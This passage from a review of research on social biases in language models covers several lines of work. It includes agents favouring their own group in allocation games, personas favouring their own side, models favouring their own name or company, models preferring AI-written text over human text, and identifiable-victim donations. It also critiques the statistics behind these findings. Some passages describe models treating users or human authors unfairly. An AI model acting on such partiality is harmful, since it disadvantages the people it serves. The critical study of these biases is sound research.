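| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.99 | 3.01 | 1.91 | 8.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 4.70 | 2.24 | 5.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
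| o4-mini | 8.18 | 1.81 | 2.81 | 5.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When agents could keep points, GPT-5.6 Terra's label effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25 and its history effect rose from 0.43 to 7.75. Most of the OpenAI models changed in the same way. Twelve of the fifteen had a label effect above 3 when they could not keep points. The median label effect for these twelve fell from about 6.6 to about 2.1 when they could, and the history effect was then larger than the label effect in all twelve. Chen concludes that the large label effect is mostly an artefact of the task in which agents cannot keep points.

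In the version where agents cannot keep points, the history effect is often small because favouritism is already near its maximum without a history. Terra's two effects add up to 10 points, the highest possible favouritism, in both versions of the task. After seeing ten rounds of play, Terra's agents gave everything to their own group, whether or not they could keep points. The option to keep points changed their choices only when they had no history.

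Chen's measure also mixes favouritism with generosity. In the costly version, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, depending on the model. With a history they kept 2.8 at most, except on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1 nano. An agent that always sends five-sixths of what it gives to its own group scores 6.7 when it has to give away all ten points and only 2 when it keeps seven, although it is equally partial in both cases. Those scores are close to the two medians. The results therefore show that a label moves fewer points when giving is costly, but not that agents divide what they give much more fairly. In one check, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. That implies they split the rest roughly 4.3 to 1.7, which Chen describes as dividing it "almost evenly".

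Giving up points is a loss only within the prompt, since a model can't spend the points it keeps. On GPT-4.1 mini, varying the number of points from 4 to 100 did not change the effects per ten points. The prompt's description of the situation may explain part of the change between the two versions. When Chen deleted only the statement that the agent would receive nothing, the share of ten-to-zero splits fell from over half to a quarter, although the agent's options stayed the same.

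Other changes of wording also had large effects when Chen tried four phrasings of each version. In the costless version, the label effect varied by 3 to 5 points across phrasings, and replacing "group" with "team" pushed GPT-5.4 and Terra to the maximum. In the costly version, the label effect stayed small under every phrasing, but the history effect was less stable. A plain-prose prompt reduced it from 3.77 to −0.10 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o. The history effect stayed above 2 points under every phrasing on nine stronger models, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those nine.

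On most of the models, more rounds of history produced more favouritism. Favouritism was already near its maximum after two rounds on Luna and Terra, but was still rising after ten on GPT-4.1 and o3. Chen also added a line to the log about two new agents, one in each group, who had joined but had not interacted with anyone. On thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, agents with a history favoured the newcomer from their own group more strongly than agents without a history did.

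### Hiding the label and hiding the name

An agent with a history often continued to favour its own group when Chen removed the labels from the final decision. But the agent still saw the candidates' names, and its log recorded which group each name belonged to, so it could look up A3 and find that A3 was Blue. The result therefore doesn't show that the favouritism persists without a reminder of who belongs to which group.

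To rule this out, Chen gave the same candidates new names and left the log unchanged. With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. With the labels visible, the new names made almost no difference on eleven models and shifted the others by at most 1.4 points. Agents needed either a label or a recognisable name to favour anyone, so the favouritism that remained without labels came from recognising individuals.

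Chen presents this as a correction to Lee, who according to Chen mistook favouritism without labels for a bias that audits miss, but Lee found no bias when the labels were hidden. The audits Lee criticises count how many compliments or criticisms agents make without checking who receives them. The alias control is still useful for other experiments that hide labels only after the agents have interacted.

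### Histories written by the experimenter

In live play, agents create the history that later influences them, so Chen controlled what they saw by replacing the ten rounds with invented ones. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split the points equally, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side. In a fourth, each group favoured itself overall, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent and the outsider had always been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly version for ten of the models, with the labels hidden and the names visible.

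| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone shares equally | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| o3 | 7.05 | 0.04 | −7.17 | −7.45 |
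| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 for every model after a history of equal sharing, and negative for every model after a history in which the agent's own group had favoured the other group. When the group's record conflicted with the individual's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still gave more to the stingy member of their own group.

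The scripts also explain why Astra showed no favouritism in live play. It split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies, so its agents saw only equal sharing. When Chen gave it a history of groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. An even split in live play therefore doesn't mean a model will share evenly in other circumstances. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but when given the scripts, it copied generosity towards the other group and hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

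### Conformity and its rivals

Chen's agents reversed their preference when the history reversed, whereas an agent with a fixed loyalty to its group should favour it whatever the others do. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. On this account, an agent uses the group label to work out which strangers the behaviour applies to, and a known individual's own record can override the label. Chen also argues that the reversal shows the models are not simply reciting the psychology literature, since a model repeating Tajfel's result would not favour the other group.

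The evidence is strong against a fixed loyalty but weaker for conformity. Chen ran two further scripts, one showing the agent only its own past allocations and the other showing only everyone else's. Most models showed substantial favouritism with either script. GPT-4.1, for instance, favoured its group by 5.36 points after seeing its own allocations and by 5.84 after seeing the others'. An agent that repeats its own past choices is being consistent, not conforming to a group. Astra is the clearest case of following others, favouring its group by 0.23 points after seeing its own allocations and by 4.96 after seeing theirs.

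Repayment is another possible explanation. Members of an agent's own group who favour the other side have also given the agent little, so an agent that rewards generosity would treat them worse even without following a group norm. The results for the stingy insider suggest that the stronger models respond to how individuals have treated them. Repayment can't explain why an agent favours newcomers from its own group, since they have given it nothing, but the agent might reasonably expect a Blue newcomer to be generous because other Blues were. Conformity, consistency, repayment and this kind of inference all predict much of what Chen observed without requiring attachment to a group.

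### Betrayal, scandal and a change of group

Chen then tested the conformity account in situations it was not designed to explain. In one, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along with them. On twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models, the agent then gave far less even to members who had not been involved, and on most models it kept 8 or 9 of its ten points instead of giving them to the other group. By round 30, Terra favoured its own group by 2.3 points if nobody had tried to repair the damage, 6.1 if the two offenders had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them.

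Chen interprets the reprimand as a signal of the group's norm, which would make its success evidence of conformity. The reprimand also shows that the other members have taken the victim's side, which would be a reason to trust them as individuals.

A single member's conduct had little effect on how agents treated the rest of the group. Fourteen of the fifteen models gave nothing to a member who cheated, and allocations to uninvolved members changed by less than a point on fourteen. Chen predicted that a winner who shared a prize with the group would make agents more generous to the whole group, but this prediction failed, with a change within 0.15 points on all except the two smallest models. Chen's explanation that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour and not from a single act is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

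In a final set of experiments, Chen offered agents a free move to another group. Agents on eight of the fifteen models never accepted, and agents on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. Those that refused usually said they were staying because members of their group had supported them. When the richest other group invited them, every GPT-4o mini agent and 93% of GPT-4o agents accepted, but almost no agents on six of the stronger models did.

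Agents were reluctant to leave their group, which resembles loyalty, but after changing groups they usually favoured the new one when dividing points. Chen wrote future scenarios in which an agent had joined another group, then had it divide points between two strangers, one from its old group and one from its new group. The agent favoured the stranger from the new group on fourteen of the fifteen models, by 9.8 points on Terra. However, when Chen asked Terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini which group they belonged to, they still preferred the old one in 79% to 89% of answers.

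## Which group a model treats as its own

Unlike human participants, a language model does not belong to a country, family or political party, so researchers have to decide which group to treat as its own before they can measure its in-group bias. The experiments with arbitrary groups avoided this problem by naming a group in the prompt, though much of the favouritism they found may have been conformity to what agents had seen others do. Other studies have treated the model's group as a human identity assigned in the prompt, the model itself, or AI systems in general. A model without a persona may also value lives in some countries above lives in others, but this is not in-group bias, because none of the countries is its own.

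When a model is assigned an identity and favours its own side, it is also unclear whether the model has the bias or is portraying someone who does. If it is portraying someone, the favouritism should change sides when the persona does, grow when the prompt emphasises the persona more, and disappear when there is no persona. A bias of the model's own should persist through at least some of these changes.

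A portrayal can also be inaccurate. A model that makes every Brazilian persona colder towards foreigners than Brazilians really are misrepresents Brazilians, even if the model itself favours no country. And if a company gives its chatbot a national persona and foreign customers get colder replies, it makes little difference to them whether the model was playing a role.

### Human identities assigned by a prompt

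Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, gave an identity to both the model and a person it read about. They used the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, to tell it to be, for example, "a white person" or "a person from Japan". The model then read about an event in the other person's life and the emotion it caused, such as sadness after dozens of job rejections, and predicted how intense the emotion was, from 0 to 100. The researchers used 6,050 events that people had reported about themselves, and identities covering four racial or ethnic groups, 21 countries and five religions. They kept each event the same while changing the identities.

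They summarised each model's results in one score:

δ = (average rating within groups − average rating between groups) / σ

Here σ is the spread of the average ratings across all pairings of identities. The average δ over the three kinds of group and seven versions of the prompt was 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B. The largest model showed almost no gap, and its δ for religion was negative under five of the seven prompts, meaning it rated outsiders' emotions as stronger.

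The usual benchmarks for Cohen's d, by which a δ of 2 would be enormous, don't apply here because σ measures the spread of averages over thousands of events rather than of individual answers. Multiplying δ by σ gives the gap in points. For Llama-3.1-8B with the standard prompt, the gaps were large: about 27 points out of 100 for race or ethnicity, 29 for nationality and 37 for religion. When the researchers rewrote the events in the third person, the gap for race fell to about 13 points, but δ hardly changed (from 1.73 to 1.62) because σ had shrunk too. Hou and colleagues note that the other three models' ratings varied little between pairings, so those models' gaps in points are smaller than one might expect from their δ scores.

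In several of the results, the models seem to be portraying their personas. The gap grew in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B when the prompt contained strict instructions to stay in persona. With one of these strict prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's gap for nationality reached about 74 points while its average rating fell to 21, so it was rating most foreigners' emotions as very weak. It may have been rating how strongly the persona would react instead of how the other person felt, though the experiment did not test this. With the standard prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave its lowest rating for any two nationalities when a Palestinian persona judged an Israeli, and the result was similar when a Ukrainian persona judged a Russian. Knowledge of the conflicts would explain why those pairs stood out, but a plain preference for one's own group would not.

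The comparison includes no human ratings from the same task, so we can't tell from it whether the portrayals are accurate. Llama-3.1-8B made white personas the most empathetic and Black personas the least. That could be a stereotype about how empathetic different racial groups are, which is a different bias from favouring one's own group.

A persona can also affect whose answers a model accepts. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a persona and a multiple-choice question, then showed it the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one. They had a model write the peers' personas at six levels of similarity, from "almost same" to "completely unrelated". In the main test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. The researchers measured how often the agent switched from a correct answer to the similar peer's answer, minus how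 often it switched to the dissimilar peer's.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, this difference grew as the two peers' personas moved apart, from 4.3 to 20.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, from 1.0 to 20.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 35.5 for Qwen3-8B. When the agent saw only one peer, most of the influence came from hearing any peer at all. The same wrong answer was still more persuasive from a similar peer, but by a smaller margin of 2 to 12 points across models and question sets. On MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time when it came from a similar peer and 30.8% when it came from a dissimilar one.

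In another test, one of the two peers was right. The table shows how often the agent's final answer on MMLU-Pro was correct when the peers' personas differed as much as possible.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

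Lei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar peers, and the middle column supports this conclusion. Qwen3-8B did not ignore them, since its accuracy rose by more than 20 points when the dissimilar peer was right.

It is less clear that the agents were favouring a group. In the researchers' sample prompt, the agent is a software engineer who values evidence, the similar peer is a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who values intuition over technical analysis. Anyone unsure of an exam answer might sensibly trust the data scientist's expertise. Looking only at agents that play artists would help separate the two explanations, because an agent loyal to its group would trust the other artist, while an agent looking for expertise would trust the scientist.

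The effect is largest when the personas are nearly identical, but a model could also show it there without preferring similar people. The model has to answer as one character and learns what an almost identical character believes, which is good evidence of what its own character would answer. A model that portrays its character faithfully would follow that evidence.

Other results fit these explanations as well as they fit loyalty. Across 57 exam subjects, GPT-4o followed similar peers more in the subjects where it did worse alone (r = −0.70). An agent that turned to a trusted adviser when unsure would do the same, and an agent that already knows the answers has little reason to follow anyone. Telling the agent not to let a shared background affect its judgement of facts also weakened its preference for similar peers. Hiding the peers' personas brought the preference close to zero, which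 was inevitable because the agent could no longer tell which peer was similar. However, similar peers remained more persuasive when dissimilar ones outnumbered them three to one, so the agents were not simply following the majority.

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) say they aim to have models portray real people. They used base models, arguing that post-training pushes a model towards a single helpful character and away from the variety of real people. Each persona was a long life story that a base model had produced in a simulated interview. The researchers matched these personas to the participants in earlier American experiments and gave the personas the same instructions the participants had received. In the dictator game, each persona divided money between itself and a supporter of its own party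 or the rival party. In the trust game, the amount the sender gave was tripled and the receiver decided how much to return, so the amount sent also depended on what the sender expected back.

The table shows how much more money players gave or sent to their own party than to the other, averaged over Democrats and Republicans. The model is Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters. The prompts for the last column also include the year of the human experiment and repeated reminders of the persona's identity and party.

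| Human experiment | People | Model, life story only | Model, with year and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

With both additions, the model's gaps come close to the human ones in all four experiments. However, the researchers judged which prompts worked best by comparing them with these same human results, which makes the match weaker evidence. Reminding a persona of its party may also make party matter more. The amounts behind the gaps match less well than the gaps themselves. In the 2014 dictator game, the model gave about 0.6 to 0.8 more than people did, whatever the parties of giver and recipient.

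The portrayal also depends on how the researchers describe the persona. When they replaced the life stories with short question-and-answer profiles, the gap for Democrats in the 2014 game was 0.26 on Mixtral 8x22B and 1.66 on Qwen-2.5 72B, compared with about 0.7 for humans.

In the dictator game, the wording of the instructions had the largest effect. When Moon and colleagues replaced only the 2014 experiment's instructions with the 2019 ones, the model's gap rose from 0.72 to 1.77. Changing only the year to 2019 raised it to 1.12. The 2019 instructions ended with a reminder in bold of the other player's party. Wording also mattered more than the year in the trust game, but by a smaller margin.

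Among the persona experiments, these games are the clearest case of a model portraying a character's bias. The same model favours Democrats when it plays a Democrat and Republicans when it plays a Republican, so the results do not show that it has a party of its own.

### The model's own name

A model may favour itself even without a human persona. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested this in 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model sees a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and writes one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. Its score is the share of all the words that it assigns in its own favour, with good words going to its own name and bad words to the rival's. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

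On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. The preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, the connection that software developers use. They suspected this was because the model no longer had information about which model it was. On the website, a system prompt appears to identify it as ChatGPT, but the API adds no such prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0, although this was a leading question.

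To test this idea, the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt that identified the model either correctly or as its rival in the comparison. The table gives GPT-4o's scores in favour of GPT.

| Setting | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98% | 90% |
| API, no stated identity | 53% | 51% |
| API, identified as ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| API, identified as the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

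The true sentence restored the preference and the false one reversed it. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that its preference for Gemini over GPT fell only to 56% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT. Models told that they were Kingo, a fictional model, also favoured Ramp AI, the fictional company said to have trained it.

Preferences for real companies also followed the assigned identity, but preferences for their chief executives only partly did. GPT-4o paired more good words with Google's Sundar Pichai than with OpenAI's Sam Altman even when the prompt called it ChatGPT, though the difference was larger when the prompt called it Gemini.

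Word associations may not affect decisions, so Lehr and colleagues also had models rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots on seven-point scales. One candidate praised GPT and was dismissive of Gemini, and another did the reverse. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the other. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. Most of the differences in these tests were below a quarter of a point. The gap of 0.18 between the first two ratings corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.76 because the model's answers varied so little between runs.

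The models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the less consistent of the two. Under its own name, it rated a medical chatbot running on Claude as slightly safer than one running on Gemini.

Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play. One of their two main pieces of evidence is that telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference, whereas they reason that a model playing a role should adapt when its role changes. But the instruction left the model's identity in place, and it is not obvious whether a model playing an unbiased ChatGPT should write GPT or Gemini after "wonderful".

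Models also paired good words with "me" and "myself" and bad words with "not me" and "them" when the prompt contained no identity, so the preference is less likely to depend on an assigned role. However, this preference could come from the same habits of language that make "We are" sentences warmer than "They are" sentences.

A separate control rules out the simpler explanation that models favour whichever name the prompt mentions. A system prompt stating that the model was not ChatGPT made it favour GPT less strongly than one stating that it was, and often made it favour the rival more.

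A single sentence can move the preference to a rival or an invented company, so it does not come from attachment to the system that is actually running. It behaves much like the persona effects described above. It can still affect users, because the public website usually tells the model its name.

### Text written by other models

In the experiments on names, the prompt or the options identified a particular model. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, instead looked for a preference for AI systems in general, without telling models who had written the texts they compared. They adapted a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. A model had to choose between two advertisements for the same product or two abstracts of the same scientific paper, one written by a person and the other by a model. Each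 pair appeared in both orders.

The version published in *PNAS* in 2025 added film summaries and used the same five models as both writers and choosers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a single-author preprint, reanalyses the *PNAS* data. Where there was a human comparison, every model chose the model-written product descriptions more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The models picked GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

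The human comparison matters because models might prefer model-written text for its quality. In the 2024 version, research assistants who did not know who wrote each text generally preferred the human-written product advertisements, but picked GPT-4's abstracts in 60% of their judgements. Laurito and colleagues therefore claimed that models discriminate against humans when choosing products, but called the result for papers inconclusive. They also described the human sample as small and preliminary.

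A preference for model-written text might reflect kinship or only style. In its narrowest form, kinship would mean that each model likes its own text best. Żatuchin tested this by separating each result into several parts:

share of choices = μ + writer + chooser + γ · own + error

The share is how often a chooser picked a model's text over the human one, and μ is the overall average. The writer term measures how strongly the models as a group favour a given writer's text, and the chooser term measures how strongly a given model favours model-written text in general. Own is 1 when the writer and the chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ measures any extra preference a model has for its own text.

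Pooled over products, papers and films, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A writer's text was most popular with the writer itself in only 4 of 15 cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same company, showed no special preference for each other's text either. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 1 or 2.

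In the typical run for which Żatuchin had the necessary records, the order of the two texts also decided the choice on about 40% of the items. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this mostly pulls the scores towards 50% and hides preferences rather than creating them. But in the cases Żatuchin could check, it did not explain the lack of an own-model preference.

Żatuchin also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The extra preference for a model's own text was about 15 points. But a passage a model writes to answer a question repeats what it would have answered anyway, so agreement with the content could explain the preference. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, both descriptions covered the same product, paper or film.

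Models that don't prefer their own text to other models' text could still favour any text they recognise as AI-written. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether models could tell AI-written text from human-written text, and they describe their experiment as measuring the effect of the style that goes with AI authorship. Style is the simpler explanation, and other work that Żatuchin cites supports it. In one experiment, models gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever had written it. In another, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Putting false authorship labels on the same texts would be a more direct test, because only a preference for AI authors should follow the label.

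A preference for style can still put people at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues warn that sellers and applicants may have to pay for an AI writing tool to compete on equal terms. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) examine self-preference in the screening of job applicants.

### AI groups and human groups

The allocation experiment by Wang and colleagues more directly compares how AI agents treat other agents and humans. The agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not over a group that the prompt described as human. This pattern held when the researchers swapped the two rows of one payoff table, so the agents were not simply preferring one side of the table.

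Wang and colleagues detected no favouritism when the other group was human. If the agents had treated AI systems as their own group and humans as outsiders, they should have shown at least as much favouritism in that case as when the other group was an arbitrary set of agents. This counts against a general loyalty to AI, at least in this task and on GPT-4o mini, the study's default model.

The agents' persona makes the favouritism between groups of agents harder to interpret. Each agent's profile described it as a pupil at a boarding school, and the recipients were students too. One agent chose the column that gave 19 points to a member of its group and took 14 from the other student, explaining that it wanted to reward "my classmate in Group A". It may have been portraying a schoolchild who takes sides, in which case the favouritism has little to do with AI systems as a group.

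Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two conditions to a learned norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses a bias that is still present. This would be masking. Alternatively, describing the other group as human may have made the agents less likely to treat the task as a contest between classmates. The allocation experiment alone cannot separate these explanations, but in further trials the agents' restraint depended on their believing that they faced humans.

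## The identifiable-victim effect in models' donations

Far fewer studies have tested models for the identifiable-victim effect than for in-group bias. Most of the evidence comes from one preprint by a single author, Raiyan, whose web page lists it as under review. In March and April 2026, Raiyan gave versions of the classic donation experiments to 16 models from nine companies. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers. No one appears to have independently replicated the results as of October 2026.

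The prompt tells the model that it has just earned $5 for completing a survey and can give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It then presents one of two kinds of letter, both adapted closely from Small and colleagues. One kind describes a hungry child, either Rokia or one of four similar children from other countries. The other gives statistics about food shortages, in one of five wordings. The model writes its donation, then rates how upsetting or touching it found the letter and briefly explains its choice. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt also describes the model as a participant in an economics study and asks it to answer "as a person would", so those donations are partly predictions of what a person would give.

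Raiyan varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. He ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0.7 but only three times at 0, because at 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word.

### The average and the spread between models

In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to an identified child and $3.79 to statistical victims (Cohen's d = 0.223), but individual models differed sharply. The table shows each model's average donations in dollars, its overall d, and its d at each temperature. A dash marks a missing or undefined value.

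| Model | Child | Statistics | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.36 | 3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.72 | 3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 5.00 | 4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | 4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.29 | 3.40 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.32 | 3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
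| Llama 3 70B base | 3.11 | 2.25 | 0.47 | – | 0.41 |
| Grok 4 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.00 | 4.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.15 | 3.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.95 | 3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
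| Llama 3 8B base | 1.40 | 3.00 | −0.70 | 0.34 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.27 | 3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Nine models gave more to the child, five gave more to the statistical victims, and two gave $5 every time. Raiyan describes GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 as "rationally inverted", meaning they favour the larger number of victims on utilitarian grounds. The results at separate temperatures make this doubtful, because GPT-5.2, which has the strongest reversal overall, gave more to the child at temperature 0. GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite, favouring the statistical victims at temperature 0 and the child at 0.7. Kimi K2.5, at the top of the table, supplied only 35 answers, compared with 130 from most models. The base version of Llama 3 8B often failed to answer in the required format, so its score is unreliable.

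Six models, including Kimi, gave more to the identified child than to the statistical victims at both temperatures. No model with results at both temperatures favoured the statistical victims at both. The evidence that some models favour an identified child is therefore stronger than the evidence that any model reliably favours statistical victims.

### How much evidence the answers contain

This experiment provides much less evidence than a reader would expect from the number of answers. For every model with a full set of answers, the average donation at each temperature is an exact multiple of 20 cents. Each letter came in five versions, so this pattern would appear if a model gave the same answer to each version in every run. In that case, repeating a prompt ten times adds no evidence beyond the first run.

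The values of d support the same conclusion. At temperature 0, d is 0.683 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Granite and DeepSeek-V3, and −0.683 for Claude Opus 4.6. With three runs of each version, the formula gives a d of exactly this size whenever a model gives the same answer to nine of the ten versions and a different answer to the other, whether the difference is one dollar or two. Claude's apparent preference for statistical victims is consistent with it giving $3 for nine versions and $2 for one of the five children.

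The runs at temperature 0.7 also look odd because GPT-OSS-120B gave $5 for every child in them, but an average of $3.80 at temperature 0. If a model gives the same answer in ten random draws, that answer should usually be its most likely one, and so should also appear at temperature 0. The ten runs may not have been independent, for example because the service returned a stored answer.

Raiyan says the headline average comes from 3,726 answers, but the degrees of freedom in his test for differences between models imply 1,855. His reported p-value, 0.000002, is also about what a simple comparison of 1,855 independent answers would give. His appendix covers all 3,726 answers and shows lower donations and smaller gaps: $3.62 and $3.32 at temperature 0, and $3.52 and $3.40 at 0.7. Combining these gives a gap of about 17 cents and a d of about 0.13 rather than 0.223.

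Treating each model as a single observation avoids counting repeated answers as new evidence. The 16 values of d in the table average 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.19, which is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p ≈ 0.08). Raiyan says in his methods section that he will do this kind of analysis, but the p-value he gives for the headline result is not consistent with it.

The $5 limit distorts the scores as well. Five models gave the full amount for every version of the child's letter, so the experiment can't show how much more they would have given. The limit hides a preference when a model gives the maximum in both conditions, and it inflates d when identical answers in one condition shrink the spread. Leaving out the two models that always gave $5 raised the pooled d to 0.265. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had already found similar generosity in dictator games, where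 Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of their money.

### One child, eight children and added detail

Kogut and Ritov found that identifying details raised donations for one child but not for eight. Raiyan's version replaced the famine letters with accounts of patients at a medical centre whose lives were in danger. Without identifying details, models gave an average of $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. With names, ages and short biographies, they gave an average of about $3.60 in both cases, with a difference of less than half a cent.

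Identification raised giving to the group by 46 cents and to the single child by 26 cents, the opposite of the singularity effect. The increase was larger for the group partly because giving to it started lower. The large human replication did not find a singularity effect either, so this result is not clear evidence that models differ from people.

Another experiment added details about one child step by step. Adding the child's age raised the average donation by 38 cents, more than any other detail. Adding sex, name and place then lowered it to $3.27, and a full story brought it back up to $3.62. A linear trend across the six steps explains almost none of the variation in donations.

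Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes a victim look like a data point. That is a guess, and the details may also have affected donations through what they revealed about the victim. In his methods section, the barest description is "a person in need", so the model would also learn from the age that the victim was a child, though in the appendix even the barest description is "a child". The full story adds that Rokia weighs only 28 pounds, which is some indication of how ill she is. Adding a name did not increase donations, and a name is one of the purest forms of identification in the experiment because it gives no information about need.

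### Reported distress and empathy

In the medical-centre experiment, the models also rated five feelings of distress, such as worry and sadness, and five of empathic concern, such as sympathy and tenderness. Raiyan used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect runs through another:

c = c′ + ab

Here c is the total effect of identification on donations, a is its effect on a reported feeling, and b is the relation between that feeling and donations with identification held constant. The product ab is the part of the total effect that occurs through the feeling, and c′ is the rest. With two feelings, the part that occurs through them is the sum of two such products.

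The total effect was 0.41. The models' distress ratings accounted for 0.111 of it and their empathy ratings for 0.024, together about a third. The models reported more empathy than distress, but their distress ratings predicted their donations better. Raiyan notes that this resembles Kogut and Ritov's finding that distress, not empathic concern, predicted what people gave.

The order of the answers weakens this comparison. The required format makes the model write the donation before the ratings, so the donation could have influenced the written ratings but not the other way round. A model that has just written "$5" may report high distress because the two go together in its training text. The ratings might still reflect some internal state that also affected the donation, but the analysis cannot show this. Raiyan accepts that it is unclear what the ratings measure.

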